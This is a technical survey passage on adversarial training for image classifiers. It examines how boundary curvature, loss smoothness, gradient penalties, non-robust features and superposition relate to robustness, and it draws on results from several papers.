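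The drop in curvature also applies only to changes in the input. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) reports that the largest Hessian eigenvalues with respect to the weights are much higher after adversarial training than after standard training.

### The boundary itself

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary directly, mainly on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same 50-layer design. One had standard training, and the other was also trained on adversarial examples with a perturbation size of 0.5. They do not report a weight for the clean loss.

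They chose 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions. These directions span what they call an adversarial subspace. The search is approximate, so the distances it finds are upper bounds.

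Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away. The table shows accuracy under perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.5 along either the nearest direction or the tenth.

| Network | Clean | Nearest direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.25% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 90.83% | 65.4% | 87.2% |

For every image tested, the standard network's boundary was within 0.5 of the image in at least ten perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary changed smoothly between those directions. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit on isolated spikes of the boundary.

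Adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary more for some images than for others, and measuring only correctly classified images hides some of this difference. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during PGD training with an unusually large ℓ2 budget of 2.5. The average margin grew, but 37.8% of the images still had margins below 0.05 at the end. That share includes misclassified images, whose margin is zero by definition.

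Paiton and colleagues measured how the boundary bends by computing the shape operator at boundary points for 50 of the images, with ten adversarial directions per image. This requires second derivatives, so they replaced the networks' ReLU activations with ELU, a smooth function. The change had little effect on clean or robust accuracy.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter next to adversarial examples and at points between two test images, with a stronger effect near the images. In the standard network, the mean curvature near an image tended to be negative, which in the paper's sign convention means that the boundary on average bends away from the image on either side of the nearest point.

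The result also depends on the directions a study examines. The boundary bent more sharply within adversarial subspaces than within random ones, and the two networks also differed more in the adversarial subspaces. A slice along a random direction, like those Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted, may therefore understate how much adversarial training flattens the boundary.

Paiton and colleagues found largely consistent curvatures in a wider 70-layer network, though they measured only ten images and eight directions because the measurements required so much computation. They trained five MNIST networks per method and saw little variation between random seeds, but used only one seed for each CIFAR-10 network. Training method affected both distance and curvature much more than architecture did.

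### Checking the curvature formula on a sphere

Several earlier papers gave formulas for boundary curvature without deriving them. Paiton and colleagues tested two of these formulas on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal 1/r, where r is the radius. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, the correct value is 0.1. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by about 150,000 on average, and one from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues was off by 0.01. Paiton and colleagues' own method was correct to within rounding error.

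The error in the thesis formula matters much more than the one in the 2016 formula. A boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, but the 2016 formula returns n numbers. If the extra number is zero and the rest are correct, the average error is 1/(nr), which matches the reported errors for that formula at every radius and dimension tested. For a CIFAR-10 image, one spurious zero among 3,072 values would hardly matter. The thesis formula projects with a gradient that it has not scaled to length 1, and its errors are too large to ignore. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work may still have computed correct values in its own setting. The correction does not affect the 2018 loss-curvature results, which did not use a boundary formula.

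### How can a flatter boundary need a larger network?

Mądry and colleagues seem to say the opposite, arguing that a robust boundary can be "significantly more complicated" than one that only separates the clean data points. In their illustration, a straight line can separate the points but not the boxes around them. The drawing is conceptual, but they also tested whether robust classification needs larger networks.

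On MNIST they started with a tiny network, with two and four filters in its convolutional layers and 64 units in the next layer, and kept doubling its size. With PGD training at ε = 0.3, the small networks ended up giving the same answer for every image, although they could learn accurate classifiers with standard training. On CIFAR-10 they compared a network with a version ten times as wide:

| Measure | Original width | Ten times as wide |
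|---|---|---|
| Training loss, standard training | 0.0036 | 0.0037 |
| Adversarial training loss, PGD training | 1.11 | 0.022 |
| Clean test accuracy, PGD training | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Test accuracy under PGD, PGD training | 43.7% | 45.8% |

The narrower network could fit the clean images but not the adversarial ones. The extra width reduced the loss on the adversarial images by a factor of about 50, but the gain on test images under attack was only 2.1 points, so most of the improvement did not carry over to new data.

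These results are compatible with a flatter boundary because the baselines differ. Mądry and colleagues compare the robust boundary with the simplest one that separates the points, while the curvature studies compare it with the one that standard training produces, which need not be simple.

Suppose that data points lie at horizontal positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Those at even positions have height 0.1 and belong to one class, and those at odd positions have height −0.1 and belong to the other. The horizontal axis separates the classes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, however, the boxes around the even points reach down to −0.2 and those around the odd points reach up to 0.2. A robust boundary has to pass below every even box and above every odd one, which no straight line can do. Three possible boundaries are:

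| Boundary | Height at position x₁ | Separates the points | Separates the boxes | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Line with small ripples | 0.01 sin(20πx₁) | Yes | No | 39 |
| Broad wave | −0.35 cos(πx₁) | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |

The wave is more complicated than the straight line but bends about eleven times less sharply than the ripples. A small network might be able to represent only the line, which is enough for standard training but not for adversarial training. A large network can represent either the ripples or the wave. Nothing in standard training removes ripples that don't cause errors, whereas adversarial training requires something like the wave. A ReLU network with one hidden layer needs roughly one unit per bend, so its required size grows with the number of points.

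Yang and colleagues provide a more general construction. If points from two classes are always at least 2r apart, the function

[ distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class ] / 2r

changes at a rate of at most 1/r, and its sign is correct everywhere within r of the data. For a finite dataset and Euclidean distance, the boundary consists of flat pieces halfway between opposite-class points. It can be flat almost everywhere and still have a huge number of pieces, because its shape depends on where the individual data points are.

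Paiton and colleagues' counts of nearby classes may indicate something similar in real networks. They recorded which wrong classes appeared along each image's 50 adversarial directions and calculated the entropy of each distribution, which is higher when the classes are more evenly mixed. In the 50-layer network, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. For deer, it rose from 1.41 to 1.98, while for ships it fell from 1.74 to 1.39. More classes nearby should mean that more separate sections of boundary surround the image, even if each section is flatter. The evidence is weak because in the wider network the entropy rose for only six classes, and it fell for cats, although it had risen for them in the smaller network.

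The measurements disagree with Mądry and colleagues' drawing on one point. The drawing shows a straight standard boundary that adversarial training has to bend, but near CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training made the measured boundary flatter. Paiton and colleagues found it flatter between test images as well, which is evidence against the idea that the robust boundary compensates by bending more sharply far from the data. None of these studies measured the boundary's total size or counted its pieces, so the claim that the robust boundary is more complicated overall rests on the capacity experiment. That evidence is indirect, since a larger network may also be easier to optimise.

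### With clean images in the loss

None of these studies measured loss curvature or boundary curvature at several clean weights. Under the first-order approximation, a larger α should leave the network less smooth, because the gradient penalty has a weight of only 1 − α. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They also trained networks on the clean loss plus λ times the adversarial loss, which is the composite loss with α = 1/(1 + λ), apart from overall scale. The table shows the networks' empirical Lipschitz constants by clean weight.

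| Clean weight α | MNIST, small network | MNIST, larger network | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 67.3 | 23.1 | 425.7 | 32,229 |
| 2/3 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 20.7 | 452 |
| 1/2 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 23.2 | 355 |
| 1/3 | 12.4 | 4.6 | 23.8 | 394 |
| 0 (pure adversarial) | 8.8 | 6.1 | 26.2 | 288 |

Most of the smoothing happened by α = 2/3. Below that, the constant followed no consistent trend, and on CIFAR-10 it rose slightly as the clean weight fell, contrary to the prediction. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved from 39.58% at α = 2/3 to 43.51% at α = 0, while accuracy on adversarial training examples rose much more, from about 76% to 93%. Fitting those examples may require larger differences between the class scores, which would raise the constant even as the network became more robust.

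The small differences may also be noise, because each figure comes from a single run. On CIFAR-10, the three mixed losses used a starting learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.01 for standard and pure adversarial training. This difference cannot explain the rise from 20.7 to 23.8 among the mixed losses, but it could affect the comparison with α = 0.

Ding and colleagues found that a clean term made the loss steeper in their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training. MMA looks for the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image, and trains on the image with that perturbation instead of using the same ε for every image. This pushes the boundary away from the image until the margin reaches a set maximum. Images the network already misclassifies enter the loss unperturbed.

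Without an additional clean loss, the loss surface became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the shortest perturbation. Ding and colleagues ran PGD at ε = 8/255 on 50 training and 50 test images and kept the perturbations that did not change the prediction. They then plotted a loss based on the differences between scores at evenly spaced points from each clean image to its perturbed version. The curves for the network trained without the clean loss were flatter than those for a PGD-trained network.

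They then weighted the clean loss by 1/3 and the MMA loss by 2/3. Most of the curves became steeper, as expected from the first-order argument, but the loss at the perturbed images also fell. Adding the clean loss had therefore made the scores more sensitive to the perturbation, yet the perturbed images were further from being misclassified. The network trained with the combined loss reached 84.36% accuracy on clean images and 47.18% under their strongest set of attacks at ε = 8/255, compared with 85.14% and 46.47% for PGD training.

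The plots show slope along a single line per image, and only for failed attacks, so they do not show whether the clean term also increased curvature.

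## Is smoothness what makes these networks robust?

Adversarial training makes a network smoother near its input images and harder to fool, but the smoothness need not cause the robustness. Researchers can test this by imposing smoothness without training on adversarial examples and checking whether the network becomes robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this in their 2018 study of loss curvature and concluded that lower curvature is the "driving effect" behind adversarial training. If a smoothed network is still less robust than an adversarially trained one, smoothness may be only part of the explanation, or the penalty used to impose it may have failed to make the network smooth where it matters.

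### How curvature shortens the distance to an error

The theoretical argument starts from an image that a two-class network classifies correctly. Let c be the loss gap, meaning the rise in loss that would change the prediction. Let g be the loss gradient at the image and ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. If the loss is quadratic nearby, a perturbation of ℓ2 length r can raise it by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower bound on the length r* of the smallest perturbation that fools the network:

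r* ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

Moving along the direction of greatest curvature, u, gives an upper bound of the same form, with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. The table uses ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and |g·u| = 0.5. (The gap of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. With two-class cross-entropy it cannot exceed 0.69.)

| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound on r* | Upper bound on r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
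| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

At a curvature of ν = 4, a step of length 0.5 can gain 0.5 from the slope and another 0.5 from the curvature. Curvature also limits how much a small gradient helps. At ν = 12, shrinking the gradient to zero raises the lower bound only from 0.33 to 0.41.

Low curvature is not enough either, because with ν = 0 the lower bound is c/‖g‖, which is small if the loss rises steeply compared with the gap c. This resolves an apparent conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to linear behaviour. Their linear classifier for 3s and 7s had a perfectly flat boundary but a 99% error rate under FGSM.

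The bounds hold for the quadratic approximation but not necessarily for the network itself. For the logistic regression example from earlier sections, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.316, slightly more than the true ℓ2 margin of 0.305. Multiplying the weights by ten leaves the margin at 0.305 but raises the bound to about 8, because the loss is almost flat where the input is classified so confidently. Using the curvature of 55 measured over a distance of 0.3 towards the boundary lowers the bound to 0.16, which is below the true margin. A penalty computed at only a single point could therefore reward confidence instead of robustness.

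### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' penalty, CURE (curvature regularisation), compares gradients a short distance apart. The sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. Estimating that average would take many gradient computations, and only a few eigenvalues are large, so CURE uses one direction that tends to have high curvature. It sets z to the sign of the input gradient, scaled to length 1, and minimises

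L(x) + γ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where h is the distance and γ the weight of the penalty. The label loss uses only clean images. The point x + hz does lie in the FGSM direction, so the training is not entirely free of adversarial inputs, but CURE asks only that the gradient there match the gradient at the clean image. It does not directly ask for a low loss there.

They fine-tuned standard CIFAR-10 networks with CURE for 20 epochs and tested them at ε = 8/255:

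| Network | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Pure adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | Standard | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet | Pure adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Most of this robustness is real. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that does not use the network's gradients left it at 44.5%. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the two CURE networks and measured 38.50% for the WideResNet and 33.70% for the smaller one. These drops of 2.9 and 2.6 points are close to the 3.0 points that the model from Mądry's group lost in the same test, so hidden gradients do not explain CURE's success.

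CURE is still 4 to 8 points less accurate than adversarial training under PGD, even though its curvature profile closely resembles that of an adversarially fine-tuned network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training has higher-order effects that CURE misses, or that they chose poor settings for h and γ. The baselines are also imperfect, because they come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained their networks from scratch.

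### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured smoothness across the whole ε-ball. Their measure is the largest error of the linear approximation:

γ(ε, x) = maximum over δ in the ε-ball of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

This γ is a property of the loss, unlike the γ in CURE, which is a penalty weight. No perturbation δ in the ball can raise the loss by more than |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x), and this bound doesn't rely on a quadratic approximation. On the one-dimensional bump that FGSM training misses, γ is 4, so a penalty on γ would detect the bump.

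Among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, those with a lower γ were more robust. Networks trained with one or two attack steps had a γ of around 10 and 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%.

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches the ball for the point where the linear approximation of the loss is worst. It adds two penalties to the clean loss, one for the approximation error at that point and one for the rise in loss there, as estimated from the gradient. Qin and colleagues also retrained the competing methods on the same networks, with the smooth activation function softplus, which makes this a fairer test of CURE than the original one. The attack used for these figures targets each wrong class in turn, at ε = 8/255.

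| Training | Clean, 28 layers | Attacked, 28 layers | Clean, 40 layers | Attacked, 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure adversarial | 85.11% | 48.79% | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 45.43% | 84.45% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 49.48% | 88.11% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 51.13% | 86.28% | 52.81% |

CURE is again 3 to 4 points less robust than adversarial training, while LLR is 2 to 3 points more robust. The larger LLR network was the only one of 49 models whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. It scored 52.84%, but Zhang and colleagues' original TRADES network scored 53.08% in the same study, so LLR's small lead over TRADES may depend on the architecture and training recipe.

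On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, LLR with two search steps reached 72.7% clean accuracy and 47.0% under attack, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. It also trained in 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255, however, both methods had only about 6% accuracy under attack, and LLR's clean accuracy was 51.2%, below the 64.1% of a published adversarially trained network.

These results are weaker evidence for the causal claim than they look because LLR, like adversarial training, searches the ε-ball for a bad point. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the training loss is at least as high as the adversarial loss at the point the search finds. Reducing the training loss therefore limits that adversarial loss, so LLR is partly a form of adversarial training.

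A more informative experiment used the linearity term alone. With two search steps, it produced 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, while adversarial training with two steps produced 0%. The linearity term works without an explicit gradient penalty because cross-entropy cannot easily be both steep and nearly linear. Qin and colleagues proved that, apart from the error of a quadratic approximation, the increase in loss predicted by the gradient is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct class. If p = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, this increase is at most 0.15.

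### Penalising the input gradient

A gradient penalty can avoid perturbed images altogether, which makes it a cleaner test. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, showed what else has to hold for small gradients to protect an image. They measured the loss as the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability, so that the prediction changes when the loss reaches zero. An image is safe if

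loss gap > ε · (size of the gradient) + (largest error of the linear approximation)

Small gradients don't make a network more robust if the gap between its class probabilities shrinks with them. Suppose a two-class network has scores of 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and a gap of 0.76. Dividing all scores by ten makes their gradients ten times smaller, but it also reduces the gap to 0.10 and leaves every prediction unchanged. Scaling the scores up can also shrink the gradients at the images without moving the boundary, as in the logistic example.

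Finlay and Oberman trained CIFAR-10 networks on the clean loss plus the squared ℓ1 norm of its input gradient, which they estimated by taking a very short step in the FGSM direction. They ran four attacks on each of 1,000 images and kept the most successful result for each image. At ε = 8/255, the penalised network had 41.3% robust accuracy, compared with 54.0% for seven-step adversarial training. However, its clean accuracy was higher (91.0% against 83.7%), and so was its robust accuracy at 2/255 (81.5% against 77.1%). Part of the difference at 8/255 is therefore a different compromise between clean accuracy and robustness to large perturbations.

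Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came much closer to the results of adversarial training on ImageNet, using an exact gradient penalty and no perturbed images. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

| Network | Gradient penalty | Pure adversarial, 3-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
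| ResNet-50 with GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| Swin-B | 77.78% / 51.58% | 77.20% / 56.12% |

Trained only on clean images, the Swin-B network reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, which is the best evidence that smoothness can cause robustness. The ReLU result looks like a failure of optimisation, since clean accuracy collapsed too. A ReLU network's gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off, which makes a penalty on that gradient hard to minimise. Earlier studies that used ReLU networks may therefore have underestimated how much small gradients can improve robustness.

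The penalty in the Swin-B run was also stronger than the one implicit in adversarial training. Its weight relative to the clean loss was 1.5 times the first-order weight in pure adversarial training, equivalent to setting α = −0.5 in the composite loss. Increasing the weight further raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The remaining gap grows with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. This would be expected if a penalty at the clean image controls the slope there but has less influence further out. The adversarially trained network was more robust than the most strongly penalised one despite having a slightly larger average gradient, so gradient size does not explain the remaining gap.

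The direction of the gradient also seems to matter. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B network with a penalty that encouraged its class-score gradients to align with the edges in each image but did not constrain the gradients' size. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training may have shrunk the gradients anyway, so this does not prove that their direction improves robustness independently of their size.

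### Smoothing with random noise

Khan and colleagues tried to impose smoothness without gradients or attacks. They added random noise to a copy of each training image, and penalised the network if its internal representations of the two images were further apart than 0.032 times the distance between the images themselves. With an ordinary linear output layer, this helped on MNIST but added little on harder datasets. They concluded that such training is "clearly not sufficient" on its own.

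This is only a weak argument against smoothness, because the CIFAR-10 network never became as smooth as intended. At the end of training, 95% of the sampled pairs still violated the limit. A penalty ten times stronger reduced violations to 40% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%. Random noise also rarely points in the few directions an attack would use.

On MNIST, they also fitted several output layers to the same smoothed representation. Changing the predicted label took an average ℓ2 change to the image of 1.79 with a linear layer and 2.93 with a layer that chooses the class of the nearest prototype. The representation was equally smooth in both cases, so the difference came from how far each output layer's decision boundary was from the images.

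### Equal robustness with unequal smoothness

PGD training and TRADES allow a similar comparison between whole networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Bridged adversarial training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with both methods and found nearly equal accuracy under 50-step PGD, 53.94% and 52.98%. They measured smoothness by the divergence between predictions on clean and adversarial images. The TRADES-trained network was considerably smoother by this measure, while the PGD-trained network had larger margins.

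In their paper, "margin" means the correct class's probability minus the highest wrong-class probability, not a distance in input space. Suppose an attack lowers the correct class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 in one two-class network and from 0.65 to 0.55 in another. Both networks still classify the image correctly with a margin of 0.10, but the divergences between their clean and attacked outputs are 0.41 and 0.02. The first network is less smooth and starts with higher confidence. Kim and colleagues also proved that the TRADES penalty acts to reduce this kind of margin. Equally robust networks can therefore differ greatly in how smooth their outputs are, although this comparison does not measure the boundary's curvature or its distance from the images.

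Averages can also hide where a network is smooth. In *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, Li and Spratling (2025) tracked how much attacks raised the loss on individual CIFAR-10 training images during pure adversarial training. This increase grew for the most vulnerable tenth of the images and shrank for the least vulnerable tenth. Attacks within the budget could fool the most robust version of the network on about 20% of training images, but about half of the images withstood a perturbation twice as large in the attack's direction.

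Training then continued with an extra penalty on score differences for the most vulnerable tenth of each minibatch. Robust test accuracy rose as the penalty grew, but clean accuracy fell somewhat. This supports a causal role for smoothness, but suggests that further smoothing helps most on images where the network is still sensitive.

### Does the path of an attack reveal robustness?

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) argues that networks can look similar along the path of a PGD attack and still differ greatly in robustness. Durgule trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, using the composite loss with α = 0.5. One network was trained at ε = 0.1 and another at ε = 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Durgule measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with three random starts.

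| Training budget | Clean | Robust at ε = 0.1 | Robust at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule recorded the loss and gradient at each attack step for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The networks' average final losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 points.

Durgule recorded attacks at both budgets, but the reported losses are for ε = 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust. Similar losses are to be expected at that budget, and they are weak evidence of what happens twice as far from the image. Separating geometry from robustness would require similar paths at ε = 0.2, where the accuracies diverge.

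Durgule also reports that the networks differ clearly in the step at which an image first fails. At ε = 0.1 they cannot differ much in how many images fail, since about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survived even the test with three starts.

The gradient directions are stronger evidence against a simple link between smoothness and robustness. At the first attack step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was more robust even though its gradient direction was less stable. However, the cosine does not measure the gradient's size, and where the loss is almost flat, a tiny change can turn the gradient sharply without making an attack easier. The study also did not use AutoAttack, so part of the larger difference between networks under PGD could come from gradients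 that mislead the attack.

### Is smoothness sufficient or necessary?

The loss is smooth in a strong sense if it stays close enough to its clean value throughout the ε-ball. If the clean loss is also low enough, no attack within the budget can change a correct prediction. A small gradient or low curvature at the image itself does not guarantee this, because the loss may rise farther from the image.

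Robustness requires a margin larger than ε, and a network can have one without being smooth. For example, a score of 10 + 5 sin(1000x) changes steeply but never falls below 5, so the prediction never changes. In practice, the robust networks in these studies are much smoother than standard ones, probably because gradient-based training cannot easily find a function that oscillates rapidly without crossing the decision boundary.

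The experiments are evidence that a loss that is both shallow and nearly linear around the images helps make a network robust. They do not show that a smoother decision boundary causes robustness, because none of these penalties changes the boundary's shape independently of its distance to the data.

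## Do adversarially trained features generalise better?

The remaining claim is that adversarial training teaches a network better features. "Better" can mean higher accuracy on the ordinary test set, better results when the network is reused for a new task, higher accuracy on corrupted or unusual images, or closer agreement with what people see.

Pure adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on the ordinary test set. It helps most when a network's features are reused for a new task, if ε suits that task. Raising clean accuracy on ImageNet has required training on both clean and adversarial images, an attack weak enough for the network, and either a large network of the right design or separate normalisation for the adversarial images. Adversarially trained networks often have gradients that people can recognise, but these are weak evidence of better generalisation.

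### Features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation of why robustness might cost accuracy. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y = +1 or −1, the definitions are

useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

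robustly useful: average of [ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is a useful, non-robust feature.

Suppose an image has two pixels with independent, normally distributed noise. The first pixel averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second pixel's averages and standard deviation are a tenth as large. Both pixels are equally useful, with an average y · f(x) of 0.71. If an attacker can move each pixel by 0.2, the first pixel's average falls to 0.57 and the second's to −0.71, so the second pixel points to the wrong class.

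The best classifier that uses both pixels gets 92% of clean inputs right, while one that uses only the first gets 84%. Dropping the non-robust feature therefore discards information about the class.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost every label looks wrong to a person. They started with a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and chose a target class for each training image. They then used PGD to change the image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, to make the network predict the target. They gave the changed image the target's label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on the original test set with its correct labels.

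The experiment had two versions. The first chose each target class at random, so an image's visible content was almost useless for predicting its new label. The second always used the next class in the list, so the visible content was consistently paired with a wrong label. Both versions were repeated on Restricted ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
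|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The next-class result is more striking, because a network that had learned only the visible content would give almost every test image the label of the next class. The new network did that for 16.2% of the images and labelled 43.7% correctly. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations instead, 65.5% of the answers were the next class and 5.8% were correct.

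The random-target result is harder to interpret because a perturbation can also add a trace of the target class's robust features. Gabriel Goh showed in a 2019 reply that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from this leakage. Leakage cannot explain the next-class result, because a network that relied on robust features there would mostly predict the wrong class.

These experiments contradict the simplest version of the claim, because non-robust features do generalise to new images from the same source. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed these features by building a CIFAR-10 training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for standard training on the original images.

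Some adversarial examples do not use features of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that a new network cannot learn to classify from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

Researchers have also used "robust feature" to mean a hidden activation that changes little under attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with α = 0.2. Its activations changed less than those of a standard network, but clean accuracy fell from 93.06% to 87.55%, and accuracy under PGD was only 10.43%. Adding a penalty on the changes raised PGD accuracy to 34.40% but did not improve clean accuracy, which was 87.14%.

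### Too many features for the available units

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes superposition as a different cause of the vulnerability. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. This works well as long as few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others and the attacker raises each of those by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the first feature, but the total shift is 0.5.

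Gorton and Lewis tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Because these networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, an adversarial example is a perturbation that increases the reconstruction error. The toy setting is useful because the true features are known and superposition can be measured exactly.

The first experiment varied how often each feature was active across 30 networks. Networks trained on sparser inputs had more superposition and were generally more vulnerable. The second experiment tested whether reducing vulnerability also reduces superposition. Training the networks with a composite loss at α = 0.5 reduced both. In the one pair compared, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

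Superposition probably doesn't fully explain the adversarially trained networks' robustness, since they were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the pattern of overlap between features matters as well as the amount.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders to 18-layer ImageNet networks trained with different adversarial budgets. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations from a small number of features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

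The robust-features account could predict the same result. A network that has stopped using non-robust features has fewer features left to represent, so its activations should be easier to reconstruct. The two accounts are compatible, and the superposition experiments do not measure how well features generalise to new data. If superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, though, a network of fixed size has to represent fewer features to become more robust.

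### Gradients that people can recognise

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful to people. Plotted as a picture, a standard network's gradient mostly looks like noise, while a robust network's gradient tends to follow the outlines of the object. Large adversarial perturbations also become recognisable. For example, when Helland and VanHoudnos pushed a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird towards the class "ship", the image gradually came to look like a ship for the adversarially trained network but like a noisy bird for the standard one.

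The two-pixel example shows how this can happen. The most accurate classifier divides each pixel's mean by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. The two classes differ mostly in the first pixel, but the classifier's gradient points mostly along the second, so the cosine between the gradient and the line joining the class means is only 0.20.

Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in a model of this kind, training against a small ℓ2 budget leaves the means unchanged but acts as if the variances were larger. In one case of their formula, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 1.87 and 0.58. The classifier then relies less on the small, reliable signal in the second pixel, which raises the cosine to 0.98 and makes the gradient easier to interpret, but also lowers clean accuracy.

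Helland and VanHoudnos argue that recognisable perturbations need only a smooth classifier with a well-placed boundary. They found that other smoothness penalties also produced such perturbations, although less robust networks gave less recognisable images. Their evidence is a set of pictures, with no measured comparison to human judgements. They avoid calling the effect "interpretability" because a recognisable gradient does not explain how a network reached its decision.

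Image generators can use such gradients. Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, worked with flow models, which turn random noise into an image over a series of steps. They ran real images backwards through a trained generator and trained a classifier to distinguish the resulting intermediate images from those the generator produces when running forwards. The classifier's gradient can then nudge a new image towards the path that leads to real ones.

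The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. On CIFAR-10, one correction using the adversarially trained classifier lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable and further corrections helped only inconsistently. But a denoising model trained without adversarial examples reached 3.45 after one correction, slightly better than the adversarially trained classifier did after five.

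### How AdvProp raised ImageNet accuracy

Goodfellow and colleagues improved clean accuracy on MNIST with adversarial training, but for years the method seemed to lower clean accuracy on larger datasets. The main exception is AdvProp, introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. It weights the clean and adversarial losses equally and uses separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial examples.

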